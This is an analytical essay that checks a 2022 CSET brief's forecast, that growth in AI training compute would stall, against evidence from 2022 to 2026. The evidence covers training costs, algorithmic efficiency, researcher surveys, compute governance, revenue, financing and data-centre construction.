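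### Nearly four years of the trendline

Much of the difference in outlook comes from the date of writing. Between OpenAI's post and the end of 2021, the trendline doubled almost 13 times, a rise of about 7,000-fold. Its projected cost reaches US GDP in June 2026, which was eight years away for Amodei and Hernandez and four and a half for Lohn and Musser. The point at which it matches the cost of the Higgs search was five years away in May 2018 and 17 months away at the end of 2021. Someone using the brief's method in 2018 could easily have agreed that the trend had several years left.

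Carey's calculation supports this explanation. He also set his limits in dollars, but he did so only two months after OpenAI's post, and his range of 3.5 to 10 years fits OpenAI's outlook.

However, actual training runs had fallen far below the trendline and used much less of the available money, so developers could still increase their spending many times over before reaching the sums in the brief. Amodei and Hernandez had argued that companies could pay for much larger runs, given enough economic incentive. In 2022 that was still a good argument for continued growth, though at a slower rate than the one they had measured.

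### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, accepted OpenAI's data but thought they could be bad news for AI progress. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts that he revised in February 2019, he argues that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing until OpenAI published the trend, they had also overestimated how much progress that growth brought and how long it could last.

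The compute of leading models had been doubling every 3.4 months, or about seven times in two years. Someone who assumed it doubled only once in two years would have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a factor of about seven. If growth fell back to one doubling every two years, progress from compute would slow to about a seventh of its former pace, assuming that every doubling helps equally. Garfinkel concluded that if compute was a main driver of progress, people should expect progress to slow fairly soon and expect to be disappointed by how far AI had come by then.

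Garfinkel called this "something like the default" interpretation, because people usually worry when a field needs rapidly growing inputs. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research and used better tools, yet the pace of new discoveries has only held steady. He argued that anyone who treats AI differently should give clear and convincing reasons.

One possible reason is that AI might match human abilities once it has about as much compute as the brain. In that case, faster compute growth would bring that point closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel thought this argument was hard to make. It requires an independent estimate of the necessary compute, evidence that developers will reach that amount before growth slows, and reason to think that compute alone would be nearly enough.

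The forum post *On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the effectiveness of its algorithms. If systems use more compute than people thought but are no more capable, their algorithms must be less effective than people thought. The author mostly accepted this but pointed out that nobody can measure capability precisely, so existing systems might also be more capable than they seemed. The author did not think worse algorithms meant slower progress overall, because on the lower estimates of the brain's computing power, AI projects could soon use as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime.

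One commenter on the post argued that how OpenAI's curve should change a forecast of human-level AI depends on the forecaster's method and prior beliefs. People who extrapolate from impressive results, and hadn't known how fast compute was growing, should move their date later, while those who estimate when compute will reach the level of the brain should move theirs earlier.

Lohn and Musser agree with Garfinkel that the growth in compute could not last, but are more hopeful that better algorithms and specialised applications would sustain progress. If Garfinkel is right, the rapid advances of the 2010s are a poor guide to how well those would sustain it. He also noted that OpenAI's data cover only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the trend has little bearing on it.

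### Laboratory and outside researchers

People who knew OpenAI's research commented on outsiders' work, so it is too simple to contrast an AI laboratory that expected growth with outsiders who doubted it. Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, commented on a draft of Garfinkel's. Lohn and Musser thank Kaplan and Girish Sastry for comments, without giving either man's affiliation. Two years after the brief, Sastry listed an OpenAI address in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he wrote with Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and others. Their comments do not imply that they agreed with the brief, but Kaplan at least knew OpenAI's research from the inside.

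Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's growth rate and scaling equations, along with a study of algorithmic efficiency that Hernandez co-wrote. They had no competing measurements.

Both groups worried about academic researchers. Brockman told the House hearing that universities could not match industry salaries and had no clear way to get enough compute. OpenAI had just used a cluster of around 10,000 machines for a system that played the video game Dota 2. Lohn and Musser warn that research will become harder for most of the field if only the richest organisations control the largest models.

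Lohn and Musser even agreed in part with Brockman about talent. They see expertise as a bottleneck that calls for major investment in education and skilled immigration. When a member of Congress asked which countries led in AI, Brockman said that staying ahead was "really about the talent". But he also said that people with no background in AI could very quickly become highly productive researchers and engineers. If he was right, expertise is easier to supply than Lohn and Musser assumed.

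## What the brief advised policymakers, and how the advice was tested and disputed

Lohn and Musser wrote for governments that want faster AI progress. They expected progress to rely more on expertise as growth in compute slowed, so their advice depends less on the June 2026 date than on how fast algorithms improve and what holds researchers back.

### Algorithms against compute

Lohn and Musser doubted that better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute, although algorithms in some fields had briefly improved almost as fast as compute grew. They compared the 300,000-fold rise in compute with a 25-fold reduction in the compute needed thanks to better algorithms, a figure from a 2020 study by Hernandez and his OpenAI colleague Tom Brown.

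Set side by side, 25 and 300,000 make algorithms look negligible. Both quantities grew exponentially, so it is fairer to count doublings. Compute doubled 18.2 times and efficiency 4.6 times. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, and the share of its growth that came from algorithms, on a logarithmic scale, is

4.6 ÷ (4.6 + 18.2) ≈ 20 per cent

The two figures also measure different things. The 25-fold saving is how much less compute a later model needs to match AlexNet's performance. The 300,000-fold rise compares the compute used to train AlexNet with that used to train AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go and has no score for recognising images. Neither figure measures how much algorithmic improvements contributed to the best models of 2018.

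The saving could be larger for more capable models. Sastry and colleagues write that better architectures and training methods have steeper scaling laws, meaning that errors fall faster as compute grows. Suppose the error is A × C^(−α), where C is compute, and a new method raises α from 0.050 to 0.055 without changing A. The compute needed to reach a given error is (A ÷ error)^(1/α), so the new method cuts it by a factor of

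(A ÷ error)^(1/0.050 − 1/0.055) ≈ (A ÷ error)^1.8

Each halving of the target error then makes the saving about 3.5 times larger. These exponents are invented, but they illustrate how measuring the saving from better algorithms at 2012's level of accuracy can understate the saving for a much more accurate model.

The AlexNet comparison may also overstate how quickly efficiency improves for other kinds of model. Researchers had worked for years on ImageNet, the image-recognition test behind the comparison, and got quick feedback on every idea. Cotra expected slower gains on new kinds of model and assumed that efficiency would double only every two to three years.

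Most later measurements show faster growth than the brief's figure. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), the CNAS study of how much compute companies could afford, collects several of them.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months |
| Image recognition, new estimate from 2022 | 9 months |
| Programs that learn to play Atari games | 10 to 18 months |
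| Programs that learn control tasks from images | 4 to 9 months |
| Large language models | 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 13) |

Scharre combines the estimate for language models with a doubling of compute every seven months for the largest models. Effective compute then doubles every

1 ÷ (1/7 + 1/8.4) ≈ 3.8 months

and algorithms account for 45 per cent of the growth, or between 35 and 57 per cent across the interval. With compute doubling every 3.4 months and efficiency every 16, effective compute would have doubled every 2.8 months. On these figures, algorithms made up for much of the slowdown but not all of it, as Lohn and Musser expected. The larger share doesn't prove that algorithms sped up, because the figures come from different fields. The new estimate for image recognition suggests that efficiency was already improving faster than the brief assumed.

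### Skilled people as the scarce input

The history of the transformer supports the brief's emphasis on expertise. Sastry and colleagues report that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, so the gain came from a new idea. But they also point out that more compute lets researchers test more ideas. A slowdown in compute could therefore slow progress in algorithms too, and extra researchers would achieve less without chips for their experiments.

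Lohn and Musser attribute the low cost of AlphaFold, their main example of progress on a modest budget, partly to more efficient algorithms and partly to its focus on a single problem. They also cite the best image classifier of the time, which needed only two days of training on 512 TPUs. Both examples show what specialised models can do, but they are weaker evidence about general-purpose language models, which by 2020 were the largest models and the ones most affected by a slowdown.

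Another of Lohn and Musser's examples, mixture-of-experts models, fits their argument poorly. They describe these models, which combine many smaller networks, as a way to build larger models with less compute. Scharre cites leaked information suggesting that GPT-4 is one. If so, OpenAI used a technique for saving compute in one of the most compute-intensive training runs of its time. Developers can use the saved compute to train a bigger model, so better algorithms don't necessarily reduce the demand for chips.

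### Talent, training and access

The first of Lohn and Musser's three recommendations is to develop and attract talent. They want the United States to invest in AI and computer science education, issue more H-1B visas (temporary visas for skilled workers) to AI researchers, and become more attractive to immigrants in general.

Their second recommendation concerns the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned federal programme to give researchers computing power, data, educational tools and technical support. A government task force was still designing it when the brief came out. Lohn and Musser wanted it to give more compute to academics, students and others without multi-million-dollar budgets, much as OpenAI had asked Congress to support academic research. But they doubted it could match the big research centres, let alone keep up with the trendline. They thought it should also teach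 people to design efficient algorithms and run large systems, and support joint work with specialists in distributed computing and programming languages.

Lohn and Musser also recommended wider access to the largest models. Training a general model takes enormous amounts of compute, but adapting it to a new task takes far less, so many researchers can build on one expensive training run if the model's owner lets them. To keep a few rich organisations from controlling the field, they asked policymakers to encourage owners to give vetted researchers access while keeping dangerous models secure. They offered no general rule for deciding which models to open up.

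Much of the brief's advice would make sense even if compute kept growing quickly. Larger training runs need experts to coordinate the chips, and fewer organisations can afford to train their own models as costs rise. The predicted slowdown matters mainly for the claim that talent will count for far more than outspending rivals.

### What researchers said they lacked

CSET tested that claim by surveying more than 400 researchers, and published the first results in an April 2023 data brief. Lohn and Musser are among the brief's five listed authors, so this was not an independent check. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully.

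The survey list included 27,172 researchers at US institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, plus 3,894 people in technical AI jobs in industry. The main round took place in June 2022. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, less than 2 per cent of the list if everyone on it was invited. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia and 29 per cent in industry.

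Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their project's budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

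In the previous two years, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, although 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason.

Gelles and colleagues also asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table shows the percentage of respondents who strongly agreed with each answer.

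| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 31 | 53 |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33 | 42 |
| More researchers | 32 | 35 |
| More or better data | 47 | 44 |
| More compute | 59 | 40 |

The changes for algorithms and compute are statistically significant and match the brief's forecast. The answers about researchers fit it less well. Most respondents valued skilled colleagues on their own projects, but only about a third strongly agreed that more researchers would advance the field.

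The results are also mixed on what the government should provide. Respondents could choose more than one kind of help, and 325 chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. The brief had warned against treating compute as the main form of support, but far more respondents chose it than chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer flexible resources. The survey didn't offer training as an option, though Lohn and Musser had specifically recommended it.

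Academics reported spending less on compute than people in industry, but using about as many GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive project. Gelles and colleagues consider GPU-hours the more reliable measure, because many academics get cloud discounts or use machines their university has already paid for. However, GPU-hours don't distinguish old GPUs from new ones, so the academics may still have had less compute. More academics than people in industry said that their compute needs had outgrown their access.

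A survey like this can show what limits the typical US researcher, but it reveals much less about frontier training, which only a few companies do. The top category for compute use began at 500,000 GPU-hours, roughly what it would take to train GPT-3 on A100s at the speed used in the brief. So few respondents reported using that much that Gelles and colleagues merged the top two categories for analysis. They found that heavy users worried most about future access, and they acknowledge that compute constrains progress on large general-purpose models.

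Researchers also choose projects that fit the compute they have. One respondent avoided work that a shortage of compute would block, and reported having "several lifetimes worth of projects" to choose from. Such a researcher wouldn't report compute as an obstacle, even if limits on compute had determined their whole research agenda.

### Lohn's case that demand was slowing

Lohn (2023) returned to frontier models in *Scaling AI*, a CSET brief dated December 2023. The brief took models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder and compared two fits to their growth, a straight line and a line with a bend. The bent line, which shows a slowdown, fitted far better. By one statistical criterion that penalises added complexity, the straight line had only a one-in-fifty-million chance of being the better model. This is strong evidence that growth had slowed, but it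 does not explain why.

Lohn thought the likely reason was diminishing returns. He used OpenAI's results for GPT models of different sizes on a set of programming problems, and converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million. By his estimate, a $10 million model would solve a problem about 64 per cent of the time, a $100 million model 74 per cent, and a trillion-dollar model just over 91 per cent. Developers had already reached 94.4 per cent by adapting GPT-4, which fits the brief's view that ingenuity can achieve more than spending.

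How sharply returns diminish depends on the measure. The failure rate falls from 36 to 26 per cent with the first tenfold increase in spending, and to about 9 per cent after four more, so each tenfold increase removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures. On a harder test, where models still fail most of the time, they would solve many more problems with the same proportional improvement. The curve also comes from only 23 problems, and the record-breaking system was built on GPT-4.

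Lohn used downloads from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, as evidence of demand. In July 2023, the two most popular language models had 110 million and 561 million parameters and more than 40 million monthly downloads each. Among Meta's LLaMA models, people downloaded the version with 7 billion parameters 25 times as often as the one with 65 billion. Lohn suggests that the smaller model is good enough for many purposes and runs on a single GPU.

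But downloads are weak evidence of demand for the most powerful models, which companies keep on their own servers. Lohn acknowledges that the data omit these models. He also wrote that companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending, but that soon changed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although these figures cover much more than training.

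### The case for compute as a policy lever

Sastry and colleagues instead ask which input governments can use to steer AI. They choose compute, partly because the most capable models need so much of it and partly because it is easier to control than ideas. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, so it is hard to hide. Authorities can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, but anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

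Governments could use this control to see who is training large models, to direct compute towards beneficial research, or to enforce rules. The proposals range from an international chip registry to hardware that regulators could disable remotely. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which proposals would be desirable, and warn of threats to privacy and dangerous concentrations of power.

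None of this directly conflicts with the survey, because compute can be a useful policy lever even if it isn't what most researchers lack, provided that nobody can build the most capable models without it. If frontier training becomes as expensive as Lohn and Musser predicted, fewer organisations will be able to do it and regulators will have fewer to watch. CSET drew a more sceptical conclusion in *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, which cites the survey to question whether compute is the key bottleneck and a convenient lever.

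Scharre agrees with Lohn and Musser that the growth cannot last, but he sees far more room before it ends. He assumes that the compute of the largest models doubles every 7 months and compute per dollar every 25.2 months, so costs double every

1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/25.2) ≈ 9.7 months

In one scenario, the cost of a training run rises from $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030. Scharre thinks large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year if they expected a good enough return. In 2022, Meta's total capital spending was $32 billion and Amazon's was $59 billion. Companies could therefore train models with about a thousand times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s. In another scenario, growth slows as costs rise, and a run doesn't cost $10 billion until 2033.

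Scharre presents these figures as projections of current trends, not as predictions. They still weaken the brief's advice against relying on compute, because a thousandfold increase leaves plenty of time for spending to matter. If growth stayed constant, the training costs he projects would reach US GDP in about 2037, eleven years later than in the brief.

Better algorithms limit how long a government can keep a capability from others. Scharre estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls roughly a thousandfold in five years, though his own growth rates give a factor of about 730. Holding performance fixed is the right way to measure the saving here, because a latecomer only has to match an older model. Scharre expects developers without access to the best chips to be two to three years behind the frontier if new algorithms remain widely available. Sastry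 and colleagues accept that compute controls weaken in this way, but argue that the most capable models will still come from the few organisations with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps working.

### What the United States did

The US government put much of its effort into controlling compute. In October 2022, nine months after the brief, it banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later an executive order required developers to notify it of very large training runs. The export ban was meant to hold back a rival, while the brief's advice was meant to speed up American research. Scharre estimated that if the controls worked perfectly, training with the chips still allowed would cost about ten times as much by 2027.

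Immigration policy first moved towards the brief's advice and then away from it. The executive order of October 2023 directed agencies to make it easier for AI specialists to come to the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and that September imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad.

The NAIRR made slow progress. Gelles and colleagues put the cost of the proposals at $2.25 billion, less than 25% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. According to Scharre, the government was starting with a pilot in March 2024 that it had not yet fully funded. Scharre thought a national facility would soften the effects of rising costs but not change the trend. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the project and called for a permanent organisation to run it.

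Developers mostly decided who could use large models. Scharre describes a shift since 2019 towards limited release, in which outsiders can use a model only through the company's servers or after vetting, while Meta and others published models for anyone to download. The 2025 plan encouraged such open releases. They reach far more researchers than the vetted access Lohn and Musser proposed, but users can easily remove the safeguards. One developer produced an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 with only 19 hours of training.

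## Checking the projection against 2022 to 2026

On the trendline, the cost of a single training run would have passed US GDP in June 2026, at more than $26 trillion. By then, the trendline was far above any training run that developers had carried out.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in late May 2020, the trendline was at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model about 61 months later, in July 2025. By that date the trendline had reached

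20,000 × 2^(61 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 5.0 billion petaFLOPS-days ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table gives the same comparison for all three models.

| Model | Release | Trendline (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Below the trendline by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 80 times |
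| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.3 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | roughly 900 times |

The actual growth rate follows from the first and last rows:

log₂(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²³) ≈ 10.7 doublings

61 months ÷ 10.7 ≈ 5.7 months per doubling

Sevilla and colleagues found the same rate for all models from 2012 to 2022. Growth was also fairly steady, with compute doubling every 5.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about every 6 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Outsiders know little about how much compute xAI used for each stage of Grok 4's training, but if the Grok 4 estimate were off by a factor of two, the overall doubling time would only change to 5.2 or 6.3 months.

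No comparable public estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The available hardware gives some idea of what was possible. A 2025 forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. Doubling every 5.7 months would give about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2026, while the 3.4-month trendline gives 5 × 10³⁰, about 2,500 times as much.

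### The cost of a single run

The best measurements of training costs come from Cottier and colleagues. They selected 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Their formula for the amortised cost of each run's hardware is

cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years of training × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value. It is slightly higher than the 28 per cent they lose over a full year because the formula uses a constant loss, although the loss shrinks steadily over time. This makes little difference for a training run of a few months.

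The cost of training leading models, including electricity, has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on cloud prices give almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the production costs of TPUs, and without models trained on them, growth is closer to threefold a year.

At 2.4-fold a year, costs rise about 50-fold between the end of 2021 and June 2026, while the trendline rises more than 57,000-fold. Cottier and colleagues started from $40 million for GPT-4 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cite a forecast of much faster growth by Dario Amodei, by then running Anthropic, who expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within another two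 years.

Developers rarely publish what one model cost, but the hardware allows a rough estimate for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which OpenAI and xAI trained in 2024. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, each probably ran for about three and a half months on a system of around 100,000 H100s that cost $4 billion to $5 billion. With the formula from Cottier and colleagues, the hardware cost of one run is

$4.5 billion × (3.5 ÷ 12) × 0.32 ≈ $420 million

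That is about twice what their trend gives for early 2025. At cloud prices, which are roughly double the cost of owned chips, the same run would cost about $850 million, not far from Amodei's $1 billion. Grok 4 used about 1.7 times as much compute, so at the same price per operation it would have cost less than $1 billion on owned chips.

Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit on the cost of its more recent training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The remaining $6.57 billion covered every training run, all experiments, free access to its models and its own staff's use of them. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025.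 If a single model had used all this money from January 2025 to June 2026, it would have cost about $10.7 billion.

That is still less than the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson, and Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would spend that much on one model in the near term. At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues found, costs would rise from $420 million in early 2025 to $13.25 billion around the start of 2029.

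The evidence for OpenAI is less conclusive. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute for all purposes in 2025, and a $13.25 billion run would have taken more than four-fifths of that. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. A $13.25 billion run would take a little over a quarter of this, so OpenAI could now afford one.

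### One run and an industry's investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. That is more than the $450 billion the brief gives for one year of Apollo, and almost nine times the corrected figure of $82 billion. This comparison alone does not show that the brief badly underestimated what companies would pay.

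But the brief's limits apply to one training run, while the $725 billion pays for buildings and equipment that companies will use for years. Many of these machines run finished models, serve cloud customers or select social media posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Even the Abilene site, at an estimated $22 billion to $28 billion, would equal 3 to 4 per cent of the four companies' planned spending, and OpenAI can use it for more than one model.

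Spending across the whole industry is approaching the brief's largest benchmarks. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 per cent of US GDP. This implies a GDP of about $33 trillion, compared with the $26.3 trillion that Lohn and Musser projected. The higher figure would delay the date when their projected training cost reaches US GDP by only about a month.

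### Revenue raised the spending limit

The brief's spending limits did not allow for revenue, which can pay for a more expensive successor or persuade investors to do so.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent sales extrapolated to a full year. This total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. That is a 50-fold increase in about 31 months, or a doubling every five and a half months. Revenue grew faster than the cost of a training run, which had been doubling about every nine months. The paper describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI.

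Even this revenue growth could not have sustained the trendline. The trendline's projected cost doubles every 3.4 months and reached about $61 billion at the start of 2024, almost thirty times the two companies' combined annual revenue. Including revenue would not have changed the brief's conclusion that the old trend must break, but it would have allowed for much more spending afterwards.

Current revenue paid for only part of the growth. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025. Investors covered the difference because they expected much larger returns later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic, with $131 billion still unspent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* proposed selling 801 million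 new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

Anthropic's results gave investors reason to expect such returns. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It also made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company then went back to an operating loss as revenue reached $17 billion.

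Revenue still grew by about 45 per cent in those three months, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. But Anthropic has already committed to paying for much more compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualised revenue in the second quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* says the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending, and could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

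*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum page, roughly estimates where saturation might begin. If five million programmers or lawyers each paid $20,000 a year for an AI assistant, the market would be worth $100 billion a year. Growth in such markets would then slow visibly between 2026 and 2028 unless the assistants could work on their own. More capable models could therefore raise the limit.

### Compute beyond the final run

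When Lohn and Musser wrote their paper in 2022, the size of the final training run was a reasonable guide to how much compute went into a model. That measure now leaves out more of the compute developers use, and it includes work that outsiders find harder to count.

Reinforcement learning accounts for some of that work. After a model has learned from text, developers have it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and adjust it to make successful approaches more likely. The model generates many long attempts, so this stage can use a lot of compute without enlarging the original text dataset. A reported dataset size and parameter count are therefore no longer enough to estimate total training compute.

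Experiments also take a large share of compute spending. OpenAI was spending about $6 billion a year on compute in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5's final training run cost $420 million to $850 million, it accounted for only about 7 to 14 per cent of a year's spending. The rest paid for other models, experiments and serving customers.

Use of trained models has also grown. Coding agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, generate far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- or fourfold (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)).

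Anthropic has nevertheless used more of its compute for research than for serving customers. Serving customers accounted for about 40 per cent of its compute spending in 2025, on Epoch AI's figures, and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. Research and use are becoming harder to separate, because developers also use their models to help build new ones. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month.

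These changes do not greatly alter the comparison with the trendline. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, close to the four- to fivefold growth in the largest training runs. Counting all of a developer's compute would raise the level considerably, but growth would still be far slower than doubling every 3.4 months.

### Financing

Epoch AI's researchers have published detailed arguments about what will limit growth next, and they reach different conclusions. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Campbell Hutcheson examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. By August 2026, Hutcheson could identify almost $50 billion of debt financing for the project.

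Most of the money came through a company set up to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders committed $34.5 billion, with the chips as collateral. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom will cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 per cent on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

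Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deals show that a developer doesn't need the full price of its machines in hand. They also show how much lenders rely on the suppliers. Only 13 per cent of the chip debt lacks Broadcom's protection, and both Broadcom and Google benefit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. If demand for AI fell, the guarantors could lose sales while having to cover Anthropic's debts.

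The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the main bottleneck instead. It cites a McKinsey forecast that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, and an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt costs up to $50 billion. From these it concludes that total investment could approach $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, which would still bring the total to almost $6 trillion.

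In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend increasingly on borrowing or savings. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that most leading AI laboratories already have more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate.

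The two positions differ partly in their time horizons. Hutcheson limits his conclusion to the near term, and his evidence covers deals worth tens of billions of dollars. Those deals are little guide to whether lenders would provide several trillion.

### Construction time and power

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer to complete. It estimated how long a developer has to wait at different levels of investment.

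| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
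| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. The delays accumulate because investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. At the growth rate of the time, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to push that to around 2035.

Power matters mainly because of these waiting times. Electricity makes up only 2 to 6 per cent of the total development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely, so even a large rise in its price would not stop a project. But a data centre can't open without a grid connection or a power plant. Hutcheson notes that sites with power and permits are scarce, and that Anthropic worked with several developers at once to avoid waiting for one to build everything.

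So far, spending has not slowed as this argument implies. Epoch AI based its 2025 projection on growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but OpenAI planned to spend three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Epoch AI had said that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used more of their compute for training.

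Construction shows clearer signs of delay. In posts copied on a web page titled *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no data centre will be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the largest sites to catch up with the earlier trend in late 2027 or early 2028, so the delay may be temporary.

### The limit of the whole economy

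Leading developers can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. After t years, their share is

20 per cent × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent in five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even as chips became cheaper.

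This raises the brief's argument again on a larger scale. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles every year, it reaches the present US GDP of about $33 trillion in 2032. Epoch AI concludes that such growth can't continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy itself. Without that speedup, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies could keep adding better chips on a constant budget.

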